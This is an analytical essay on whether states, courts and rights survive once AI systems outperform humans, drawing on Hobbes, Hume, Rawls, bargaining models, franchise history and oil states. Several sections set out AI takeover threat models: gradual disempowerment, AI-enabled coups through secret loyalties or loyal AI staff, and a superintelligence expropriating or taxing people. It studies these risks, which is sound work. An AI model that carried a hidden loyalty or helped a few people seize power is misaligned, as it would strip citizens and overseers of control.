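# Political and social order when humans are no longer the most intelligent actors

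## The claim that political order rests on human pre-eminence

People invented states, courts, elections and armies when nothing else on Earth could reason, plan or learn as well as they could. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians, and later economists and AI researchers, have asked what would happen to society if machines became better than people at these things. One answer is that political arrangements could stop working, because nobody designed them for a world with anything more intelligent than humans.

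Humans are pre-eminent in intelligence as long as no other actor on Earth reasons, plans and learns better than they do across most fields. A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Human pre-eminence could end well before anyone builds a superintelligence, because a system somewhat better than humans in most fields would end it. A political structure is a lasting arrangement by which a society makes and enforces binding decisions, such as a constitution, a court system or an army.

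### The argument in steps

1. Political structures depend on humans being the ablest actors on Earth.
2. Humans may cease to be the ablest actors on Earth.
3. A structure that loses something it depends on may fail.
4. Therefore political structures may fail once AI systems surpass humans.

The conclusion follows, but it states only that something is possible, not how likely it is. Most of the difficulty is in premise 1, which requires that human pre-eminence helped sustain political structures. Pre-eminence might instead have been only a background condition when people wrote their laws. The absence of satellites was also a background condition for every constitution written before 1957, and none of them collapsed because Sputnik was launched.

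One possible basis for political order is rough equality, which Thomas Hobbes and David Hume both pointed to. When no one is strong or able enough to ignore the others, everyone has a reason to want common rules. Another possible basis is rulers' need for their people as soldiers, taxpayers and clerks. This need gives ordinary people a good outside option, meaning what a party would have if it refused to cooperate. For example, they can strike, which a government that depends on their work has reason to fear.

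Political order may also depend on accountability, the duty of decision-makers to disclose and justify what they do and to face sanctions. Accountability can survive a capability gap between decision-makers and those who must judge them, as long as the gap is bounded and the judges can still assess performance. For example, a hospital board with no surgeon on it can still count how many patients die. If the gap is radical, the board cannot tell good work from bad. Political order may finally depend on belief. People obey governments partly because they accept their legitimacy, the right to rule as distinct from the power or skill to do so, and they may believe that only humans can have this right. A sense of falling in rank, which political scientists call status threat, can change how people vote even when they have lost nothing material. These four dependencies are separate, and evidence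 for one is weak evidence for the others.

### What it would mean to fail

The most familiar case is collapse, as in Somalia, which for years after 1991 had no central government able to enforce a decision across the country. A few people can also capture a structure, which then keeps working but on behalf of fewer people than before. In 1297 Venice began to restrict its Great Council to families that already sat in it, and the republic lasted another five centuries as a hereditary oligarchy.

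Political institutions can keep operating after they lose their power. Under Augustus, the Roman Senate still met and Romans still elected consuls, but Augustus commanded the legions and made the important decisions. Some AI researchers expect a similar change, which they call gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in each. The change would be hard to notice because elections would still take place.

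Orderly replacement differs from the other kinds of failure. In November 1976 the Cortes, the legislature Franco left behind in Spain, passed the law that ended its own existence, and Spaniards approved a new constitution two years later. The old structure was gone, but hardly anyone would call the result a disaster. A handover, the transfer of lasting control over society from humans to AI systems, could happen this way if people chose it, or it could happen gradually without a decision. None of these historical cases involved a superior intelligence, so they show what it can mean for a political order to "fail" but are not evidence that AI would cause such a failure.

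### Neither a machine coup nor mass unemployment

Discussions of the subject often shift to the better-known worries that AI systems will seize power or put people out of work. These are separate from the claim, because either could happen without AI becoming more intelligent than humans. Power looms had no intelligence, yet they ruined handloom weavers, and an AI system no more intelligent than the people guarding it might still take over a badly secured power grid.

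The claim could also be true if both worries proved unfounded. In an imagined country where they have, every AI system does what its owner asks and every household receives a comfortable income. Machines guard the borders and a tax on data centres funds the government, so it needs neither recruits nor wage-earners. Ministers sign budgets they cannot understand because the AI system that drafts them is right more often than they are, and the opposition cannot understand the budgets either. A dozen people, who may be kind, control the AI systems. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which requires that nobody hold unchecked power to interfere in a person's life, even power they never use. By that standard, the country's citizens are not free, even though their constitution has not changed.

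The example shows only that such an outcome is possible. If the machines obeyed the courts before they obeyed their owners, the same country might be better governed than any today. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whom obedient machines obey. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that not everything depends on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. They list "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, as a danger distinct from AI takeover. They think aligned systems could help with some of the other problems, but that an agreement to share power is feasible only if people reach it before such systems arrive.

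### From Turing to Pachocki

The earliest well-known statement already contains both worries. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) expected opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He also said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage people should expect them to take control. He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines to prevent this.

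Turing did not explain how machines would get so far ahead. His wartime colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, offered an explanation in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems building better AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. Good opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

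After sixty years in which this was speculation about a distant machine, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (February 2026) that humans either have already lost first place in intelligence or will lose it within a couple of years. He considers this more important than any effect on jobs. He compares humanity's new position to sleeping next to a tiger, which people avoid because they cannot restrain it as they can a pet rabbit. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), follows his reasoning into economics. Humans own all property today and AI systems own none, but on this reasoning such intelligent systems would find a way to change that. Wages and welfare payments would then last only as long as the machines allowed. Smith compares this future to that of the native peoples of North America, who survived conquest but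 lost control of their collective future.

Seven months later, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, made a similar statement in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that machine intelligence is starting to exceed that of humans "in transformative ways". Based on internal results that outsiders cannot check, he expects progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, and he fears that no one is prepared. Much of the essay concerns alignment and the monitoring of models. Near the end, he writes that a few people operating a large computer will be able to do what once took thousands of experts, and he wants safeguards against the resulting concentration of power.

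These four authors argue mainly for premise 2. They describe machines surpassing humans and infer that control will go to the more capable. Smith on property and Pachocki on concentrated power come closest to identifying a part of the political order that would fail, but neither explains how. The tiger example shows why weaker creatures are in danger near stronger ones, but it has no bearing on whether a court or a parliament needs its members to be the most intelligent beings.

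### Where AI stood in autumn 2026

The evidence for premise 2 is strong in some fields and thin in others, and it is clearest in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, including the Riemann Hypothesis. In computer security, Pachocki says the models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of systems.

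The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that developers can train a system to superhuman level if they can reproduce the task inside a computer. Go and programming languages have exact rules, and mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check them automatically. A simulated robot can learn to walk because the floor does not react to its movements. Hammering a nail is much harder because a small error in simulating the grip produces a technique that fails with a real hammer. Nobody can simulate other people well either. Lee finds the effect of AI outside mathematics, programming and security surprisingly modest, and he does not expect massive disruption of other professions in 2027 or 2028.

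A new test of office work supports the same conclusion. Google DeepMind and the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis worked with experts from 83 occupations to assemble 200 tasks, each of which would take a specialist three to eight hours. One task is to compare a building's floor plans, sections and elevations and find doors and windows that do not match. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, met 56.6 per cent of the harder criteria. This figure is a weighted average of requirements met, not the share of projects finished, and it does not show how specialists would score on the same criteria.

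Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tried the same model on longer assignments for One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He judged it to be "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. It wrote a business plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether it could run the business. It also produced a cleverly designed piece of economic research that, at 182 pages, was too long to publish. When he asked for a course on poetry, it built an accurate but joyless website and did not identify the fault until he complained. In NDTV's *Three Most AI Resilient Skills, According To Godfather Of AI*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, lists top-level creativity, manual dexterity and empathy as remaining human strengths.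 On empathy, he adds that people sometimes rate AI-written replies above those of human doctors.

On the strict definition, human pre-eminence has not ended, because AI systems do not yet outperform humans across most fields. Pachocki would reply that this is the wrong bar, because a system only has to surpass enough human abilities to be very useful or very dangerous. The implications for politics are mixed. Much of governing consists of dealing with people, where Lee expects AI to progress slowly, but AI systems are already strong at breaking into computer systems, which is a means of coercion.

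### If intelligence is not one scale

The argument about the "ablest" actors assumes that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) reject this assumption in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They argue that intelligence, like health, is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so calling behaviour intelligent is partly approving of it. Psychologists have tried to avoid this problem with *g*, a statistical factor that captures how far scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. But a common cause is only one of the causal structures that would fit such data. The same difficulty arises with machines. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, whereas Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, and a system could meet either standard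 without meeting the other.

Whether a machine is more intelligent than humans also depends on whether it is compared with individuals or groups. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes the combined intellect of all humanity in the comparison, which sets a far higher bar than any single expert. The economist Glen Weyl says in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in collective systems. If he is right, political order has survived even though people have long lived under systems more intelligent than themselves. One reply is that these older systems consist of people, so although a ministry has more information than any citizen, it cannot operate when its clerks stay at home.

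A more hostile objection is that predictions of superintelligence serve the companies that make them, as James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). He says that by warning of catastrophe, executives present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, justify enormous investment and draw attention away from warehouse workers whom software already monitors and dismisses. Political theorists would recognise this as a case for guardianship, meaning rule by those who supposedly know best, without control by the governed. Pachocki partly fits this description. He warns of the danger and also says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he also asks for outside auditors and a slower pace, which someone who wanted to act without constraint would be unlikely to do. A speaker's interest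 in a prediction is a reason to check the evidence for it, and mathematicians did check the proofs.

If both objections hold in full, premise 2 needs rewording, since "ablest" has no single meaning. But political structures never relied on a general quantity of intelligence. They relied on particular abilities, such as raising revenue, fighting, drafting laws and spotting their loopholes, and telling whether an official is lying. People can compare humans and machines on each of these without settling what intelligence is. O'Sullivan holds that software which mediates employment, welfare and policing has already become a political institution, controlled by a small corporate elite, and that none of this requires superintelligence. His objection therefore strengthens the concern about capture by a few. The objections do rule out a single day on which machines overtake people and politics changes,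 because machines could surpass people in different abilities at different times. For example, a parliament might lose its grasp of the budget years before robots could arrest citizens.

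## Rough equality of ability as a basis of political order

The oldest reason to expect political trouble from a more intelligent actor comes from Thomas Hobbes and David Hume. In 1651, Hobbes based his argument for political order on people's rough equality of ability. A century later, Hume asked what people would owe to rational creatures far weaker than themselves, and his readers have always been able to imagine themselves as the stronger party.

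### Hobbes and Hume

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal in body and mind. Some are stronger than others, but the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks people are even closer in mind, because prudence comes from experience and everyone gains experience at the same rate. He adds that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, which he considers the usual sign of an equal distribution.

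Hobbes argued that equality at first causes conflict, because people of similar ability have similar hopes. They become enemies when they want the same thing, and each has a reason to strike first. In the war that follows, nobody, "how strong or wise soever he be", can count on living out a natural lifespan. Everyone therefore has a reason to give up the freedom to do as they please, provided that others give it up too. The strong have this reason only because the weak can kill them. Hobbes's comparison of minds also left out skill in reasoning from general rules, which is where AI systems are strongest. He called this skill science, and he excluded it because few people had it and only in a few subjects.

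In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume treats justice as a set of rules, mainly about property, that people follow because the rules are useful. He tests this idea by changing the conditions. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need property, and after a shipwreck people may grab whatever keeps them alive. He then imagines rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He concludes that humans would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity but nothing as a matter of justice, and that the creatures would hold their possessions only by human permission.

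Hume's examples suggest that gentle usage is an unreliable protection. He says that Europeans' superiority over the "Indians" tempted them to imagine themselves in this position, and that they threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He adds that men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery, although women can usually "break the confederacy" of men and win a share of rights. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that on this view only rough equals belong to a true society, and their interests help determine its rules.

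### Rawls and Gauthier

Twentieth-century philosophers turned these remarks into an explicit condition. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) imagined people "sufficiently equal in power and ability" that none can normally dominate the others. He later listed this rough equality among the "circumstances of justice", the conditions that make cooperation possible and necessary. Another is moderate scarcity, where there is too little for everyone to take what they like but enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

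Rawls wanted terms of cooperation that did not depend on the parties' strength. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, he asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own characteristics and circumstances. Someone who might turn out to be weak would not choose rules that favour the strong. But a party that knows it is strong has no selfish reason to choose principles this way. Rawls relied on such a party to have a morality, which he took to mean accepting principles even when they are to one's disadvantage.

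In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interest alone gives people a reason to keep fair agreements, because others will cooperate only with partners they can trust. In his theory, people bargain from a starting position that excludes anything they gained by making others worse off. Gauthier accepted that when parties are unequal and one would benefit most by coercing the other, his theory gives that party no reason to refrain.

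In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether Rawls's condition of rough equality would hold between humans and AI systems that counted as persons. They argue that rough equality depends on the fact that humans have vulnerable bodies, die, and cannot be in two places at once. An AI system with only ordinary human abilities could copy itself easily and last indefinitely, so rough equality could end before anyone builds a superintelligence. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave this open because such a system would still need electricity and people could still destroy it.

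### A bargaining example

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two parties will divide the benefits of cooperation. In his model, they choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, where a party's gain is what it receives beyond its outside option, the amount it would get without a deal. If they are dividing a fixed sum, each gets its outside option plus half of what remains after subtracting both outside options from the sum.

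Suppose two groups produce 100 together. If each could get 20 alone, the surplus is 60, and dividing it equally gives each group 50. If one group could get 90 alone and the other only 2, the surplus is 8, so each gains 4 and they receive 94 and 6. The product of these gains is 16, while a split of 95 and 5 would give gains of 5 and 3, with a product of 15.

This agreement can still be bad for the weaker group, even though both groups prefer it to none. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, stresses that a party's outside option can be worse than what it had before the two sides met. Suppose the weaker group used to live on land that yielded 20. If talks failed, the stronger group would take the land and the weaker group would have only 2, so it accepts 6. Gauthier's starting point would rule out this bargain, but his own theory gives the stronger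 group no reason to adopt that starting point.

The stronger group could be AI systems or people. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni's model describes a bargain between the people who control it and everyone else.

### What the example leaves out

The equal division of the surplus assumes equal patience and skill. If the stronger group could wait longer and took three quarters of the surplus, the split would be 96 and 4.

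The weaker group may also be able to do damage. If it could destroy 30 of the stronger group's 90 in a conflict, without losing any of its own 2, the stronger group's outside option would fall to 60. The surplus would rise to 38, and the weaker group would receive 21 instead of 6. Hobbes's secret plot can therefore raise the weaker group's share even if nobody carries it out. But if the stronger group could get 900 alone and the two produced 910 together, the same threat would still bring the weaker group only 21, now out of 910. That may be enough if goods become cheap, but it may not be if both sides need the same land and energy and the stronger group can outbid the weaker for them.

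Neither humans nor AI systems are a single party. Mohseni shows that if an AI system can buy what it needs from several identical groups of humans, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. The bargaining power then belongs to whichever group controls something the system cannot get elsewhere, such as computer chips, and other people depend on how that group treats them.

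The example also leaves out changes in power over time. A party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates why agreements to share power have to come early. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything, but once one of them has superintelligence, it will have no incentive to share. Until then, neither knows which of them will be stronger, and that uncertainty can partly serve the purpose of Rawls's veil of ignorance by giving both a reason to agree to fair terms.

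Finally, the stronger side may care about the weaker. In Mohseni's model, an AI system acts as if it gave some fraction of its concern to human welfare and the rest to its own goal. Suppose it no longer needs humans, and keeping them as well off as before means giving up nine units of its own goal for every unit of human welfare. It will do so only if the fraction is at least nine tenths. If it has to give up 99 units, the fraction must be at least 99 hundredths. The care required approaches perfect alignment as AI systems become more productive, but only if their goals are insatiable. A system with limited goals could provide Hume's gentle usage with much less care.

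### Why an uncaring ruler might hold back

Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reaches a milder conclusion with similar tools. He assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and that no government can punish. If several such systems compete, people can move to the one that takes the least from them. If there is only one, it may behave like the autocrats whom the economist Mancur Olson described, who tax their subjects instead of plundering them because they expect to collect again next year.

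Suppose an AI system can either tax people 6 every year, or seize 10 this year and only 2 in every later year because people stop producing. It does better by taxing if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient, and he warns that making AI systems short-sighted for safety could backfire. Even a system with only one chance to steal might have to pay people in advance, since they could refuse to produce a surplus until it did. In his models, the worst outcome occurs only if the system is short-sighted and people can neither punish nor escape it.

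These checks work only while people produce something of value to the system. Thompson thinks people will keep doing so, because a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than mundane work, even if it could do that work faster. Mohseni replies to this kind of argument that what humans add must be worth more than the resources they need. Horses were still useful after tractors and motor vehicles arrived, but the United States lost most of its horses and mules. Thompson and Mohseni both deduce their conclusions from assumptions, and nobody has observed a case that would decide between them. Even if Thompson is right, people would keep their property only as long as the superintelligence allowed it. He accepts that his reasoning describes a rational slave-owner as well as a rational autocrat.

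### Duties to people who cannot bargain

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker side. The treatment of disabled people complicates that generalisation. The theory that justice exists only among those able to help or harm one another implies that nobody owes justice to a person with a profound intellectual disability. The British political theorist Brian Barry thought this implication refuted the theory, and he argued in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that justice consists of impartial rules that nobody could reasonably reject, whatever their bargaining strength.

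Martha Nussbaum made disability central to *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argued that social contract theorists confuse the people who make the rules with the people the rules are for, and that human dignity gives people claims whether or not they contribute anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that Rawls's earlier theory could include children because they have the potential to develop a sense of justice, but that he postponed a full discussion of people who lack that potential.

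Barry and Nussbaum describe well what many people believe they owe to others, but how people have acted is mixed. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilise people it considered "feeble-minded", and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. In 1971 a parents' association sued Pennsylvania for keeping children with intellectual disabilities out of its public schools, and the settlement opened the schools to them. In 1975 Congress gave disabled children nationwide a right to schooling.

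The disabled children had no means of threatening Pennsylvania, so in this case the strong did enforce a duty on themselves. But the strong were divided, and those who cared about the children had some power over those who did not, because parents could sue, judges could give orders and voters could remove legislators. Many of these adults also knew that they might one day become disabled or have a disabled child. The children's rights still depended on rough equality among the adults who argued over them.

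By analogy, humans could be safe among more capable AI systems if they had an ally powerful enough to make the others comply. That ally might be a group of people who control AI systems, or AI systems themselves. Mohseni similarly argues that law can protect people who have lost their bargaining power only if whoever enforces it cares about them or has to obey it. AI systems would not share the motives of the parents in Pennsylvania, since an AI system has no human children and cannot become a disabled human.

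### States and firms as superior intelligences

Another objection is that rough equality ended long ago. No citizen can match an army or a large bank, yet constitutional government exists. In a talk reported by the Harvard Gazette, Glen Weyl used Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management, to illustrate his idea of collective superintelligence. Nobody could have taught every worker everything about making a car, but workers received carefully chosen information about the whole production process and used it to improve their own step.

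Historical evidence supports the reply that such bodies cannot run without their staff. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin, but many civil servants refused to work for the new government, workers went on strike, and it collapsed within days. Even Hobbes's sovereign, who has almost unlimited authority, has only the strength he gets from his subjects. An AI system that could run a ministry or an army without human staff would not depend on people in this way. Mohseni cites an argument by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues that states and economies have served people partly because they relied on human labour and thought.

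People often fail to refuse, however. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion, under orders to shoot Jews in the Polish town of Józefów, offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of some 500 men stepped forward. Machines built to reject unlawful orders might do better. Replacing human staff therefore removes one check that has sometimes worked, but not every check, and it gives the builders of the machines control over what replaces it.

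Under Weyl's comparison, humans also have a better chance than one person would have against one machine. Hobbes expected the weakest man to rely on allies rather than win a fair fight, and people with their own AI tools could still form an alliance. They would need what Weyl calls common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In his example, everyone can see that the emperor has no clothes, but they realise that the others see it too only when a child laughs in public. Weyl thinks social media have damaged this kind of knowledge. Copies of a single AI system might coordinate much more easily than eight billion people do.

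## States that need their people, and what could replace that need

Few people have been able to threaten a government with weapons, but large groups have been able to stop working, withhold taxes or ignore orders. One theory holds that ordinary people won political rights because they had that power. If it is right, AI systems that replace clerks, taxpayers and soldiers could undermine those rights.

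### What rulers have needed

The idea dates back at least to the fifth century BC, when an anonymous critic of Athenian democracy, whom historians call the Old Oligarch, conceded that the poor had a fair claim to more power than the rich because poor men rowed the warships that made Athens strong.

The American sociologist Charles Tilly based a history of Europe on the same idea in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Rulers wanted to fight wars, which required money, food and men. Their subjects had these and resisted giving them up, so rulers had to bargain. A king who wanted a new tax might have to let an assembly vote on it. In the 1790s, France began raising mass armies by conscripting its own citizens. From then on, states needed much more from ordinary households, and in exchange they gradually took on duties such as pensions and schooling.

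In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi assumed that rulers take as much revenue as they can, and asked what limits them. One limit is that force is expensive, since no government can post an inspector in every household. Taxes cost much less to collect when compliance is "quasi-voluntary", meaning that people choose to pay, although the state punishes evaders it catches. They do so when they believe that the ruler will keep his side of the bargain and that their neighbours are paying too, so a ruler who breaks his promises loses revenue.

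In all these accounts, rulers need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can withhold effort or refuse orders, so rulers concede rights to keep them cooperating. But rulers who need people can also force them to work. Caribbean planters depended entirely on enslaved workers and gave them no rights. White governments in South Africa relied on Black miners for most of the twentieth century and denied them the vote. After the Black Death made labour scarce, many peasants in western Europe won better terms, while landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually bound peasants more tightly to the land. Being needed gives people something to bargain with, but it helps them only if they can act together and if rulers would lose more by coercing them than by giving way.

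### Why elites gave votes instead of money

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why the rich men who ruled nineteenth-century Europe gave votes to poor men who would use them to tax the rich. Handing out money would have been cheaper, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that nobody would have believed a promise to keep paying.

In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can occasionally overthrow it. A revolution destroys part of the economy, and in most years the poor are too disorganised to attempt one. When they do organise, the elite can offer them money, but everyone knows that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The right to vote, by contrast, remains after the poor have dispersed, and they can use it to set taxes every year.

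Suppose taxing the rich could bring each poor person 5 a year, and a revolution would bring them 3. If the poor can threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten, an elite that pays only under threat will pay each of them an average of 0.5 a year. That is less than a revolution offers, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If they can threaten a revolt in eight years out of ten, the same elite will pay an average of 4 and can keep its power. This simplified version leaves out people's preference for money now over money later. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but no real democracy until 1919.

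The historical record fits the theory fairly well in the four countries examined. In 1831, after a year of rural riots, the British prime minister Earl Grey told Parliament that the aim of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The reform passed in 1832 and gave Britain an electorate of 813,000 in a population of about 24 million. The next large extension of the vote, in 1867, followed an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park. In Sweden, Conservatives blocked a proposal for full male suffrage in 1917. A reform passed a year later, after an economic crisis and protests that frightened them.

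Acemoglu and Robinson also consider rival explanations for the extension of the vote. If Enlightenment ideas persuaded the elites, it is hard to see why they took so much longer to do so in Sweden and Germany than in Britain and France. The Conservatives' defeat in the election after their own 1867 reform counts against the idea that British parties were competing for new voters. But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values best explain votes for women. British suffragettes bombed railway stations, but they won the vote without ever coming close to starting a revolution. Four European countries are also a small sample, and Acemoglu and Robinson describe the American evidence as more mixed.

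The vote may not deliver the redistribution the model predicts. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, found that democracies collect clearly more tax as a share of the economy, but found no robust effect of democracy on inequality. Rich people can capture a democracy, and middle-class voters can direct its spending towards themselves.

In the model, a rare threat of revolt can produce lasting rights, but only if the revolt would succeed. This implies that people who think AI is about to take away their ability to revolt successfully should ask for votes and constitutional protections rather than money.

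### When refusal stops mattering

Suppose rulers would lose 30 units of output by granting people a set of rights. If they refuse, people will stop work, and the stoppage has a 0.6 probability of succeeding, in which case the rulers lose everything that people supply. If people supply 60 of the 100 units produced, the rulers' expected loss from refusing is 0.6 × 60 = 36, which is more than 30, so they grant the rights. If machines have taken over most of the work and people supply only 10 units, the expected loss is 6, and the rulers refuse. The two losses are equal when people supply 50 units, because 0.6 × 50 = 30.

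That point could pass without any visible change. Output could be higher than ever, and the same rulers could hold the same opinions. The starting figure is close to reality. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for more than a century. That share is only a rough guide to what a stoppage would destroy, but it suggests that any large loss of economic leverage is still to come.

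The probability of success matters as much as the share of output. Suppose people still supplied 60, but better surveillance let the police arrest organisers early and cut the probability to 0.3. The expected loss would then be 18, and the rulers would refuse even though people did most of the work. Automating the police could therefore weaken people sooner than automating offices.

A small group can also matter far more than its output suggests. If the 10 that people still supply includes running the power stations, a stoppage could halt all 100, and the expected loss would be 60. In May 1974 Protestant workers in Northern Ireland, including power station staff, went on strike against a new government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. The government fell within two weeks. The strikers used their leverage against many of their fellow citizens.

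Rulers who expect to lose only 6 units of wealth from a threatened revolt may still offer concessions that cost them 5. If machines make food and housing very cheap, those 5 units might buy a comfortable life for everyone. But the rulers could stop paying once the threat receded. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, extending the vote solved this problem.

### How AI could replace workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials

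People have influence because societies run on their labour. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do more complex work. AI may compete with them for that work too. Firms that keep people in charge of every decision would lose business to firms that do not, and states would face the same pressure from rival states. Employers also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for people, but have few such obligations for software.

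Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that governments would then collect less income tax from wages just as more people needed support. To pay its bills, a government would have to reach an agreement with the AI companies, which would gain influence over its spending. In Carvalho's account, the power to strike would pass from workers to the companies that replace them, which could threaten to cut off a country or a business that displeased them.

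Kulveit and colleagues argue that armies and police forces restrain governments in two ways. A government cannot badly mistreat the part of the population it recruits from, and individual soldiers and officers can refuse orders. Drones and automated surveillance weaken both restraints. This part of the argument has the most direct evidence. Carvalho cites research on China by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments bought facial-recognition systems after episodes of unrest and that unrest then declined. But people still operated those systems, so the findings show that AI can make protest less effective, not that it can replace the police.

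Refusal helped defeat the Kapp Putsch and, in August 1991, an attempt by Soviet hardliners to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, but the unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make the cooperation of such units unnecessary. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that the army later adopts. Or a small group could keep exclusive control of a system far better than any rival's at hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy. Building systems to reject unlawful orders would partly close the first two routes, because both depend on what the systems are built to obey.

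*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how AI might affect public services and employment. Governments build schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax, and companies offer good terms to employees whom competitors want to hire. If AI does the work, both lose these incentives. Drago and Laine accept the common reply that parents will always want human teachers, but say it does not explain who would pay for the school.

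These predictions rest mainly on reasoning about incentives, but governments also act for other reasons. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. He also considers a future in which powerful AI is cheap enough for small organisations and even individuals to run, so no company could coerce a country by cutting off its access. But he thinks rulers could stop needing workers in that future too.

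### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already rely largely on income that takes few of their citizens to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, because they collect rents from a resource, usually oil. Drago and Laine report that oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The average government in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 per cent of its revenue from corporate taxes in 2022. Drago and Laine expect that share to rise towards oil-state levels as AI companies replace wage-earners as the main source of tax.

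In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that heavy exporters of oil and minerals scored lower on a ten-point scale of democracy five years later, after allowing for income, religion and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. He found some support for two explanations, that governments with oil money face fewer demands because they can keep taxes low, and that they spend more on repression.

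Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Kuwait might have been a monarchy without oil, so comparing it with Denmark proves little. They therefore compared each of 168 countries with its own past, using data going back as far as 1800. Countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on resources, and in many tests they became more democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data in 2014 and found that oil did hold back democracy from about 1980. Before the nationalisations of the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit, so governments received less of the money that could make them less dependent on taxpayers. That timing supports the mechanism, although researchers still disagree about how large the effect is.

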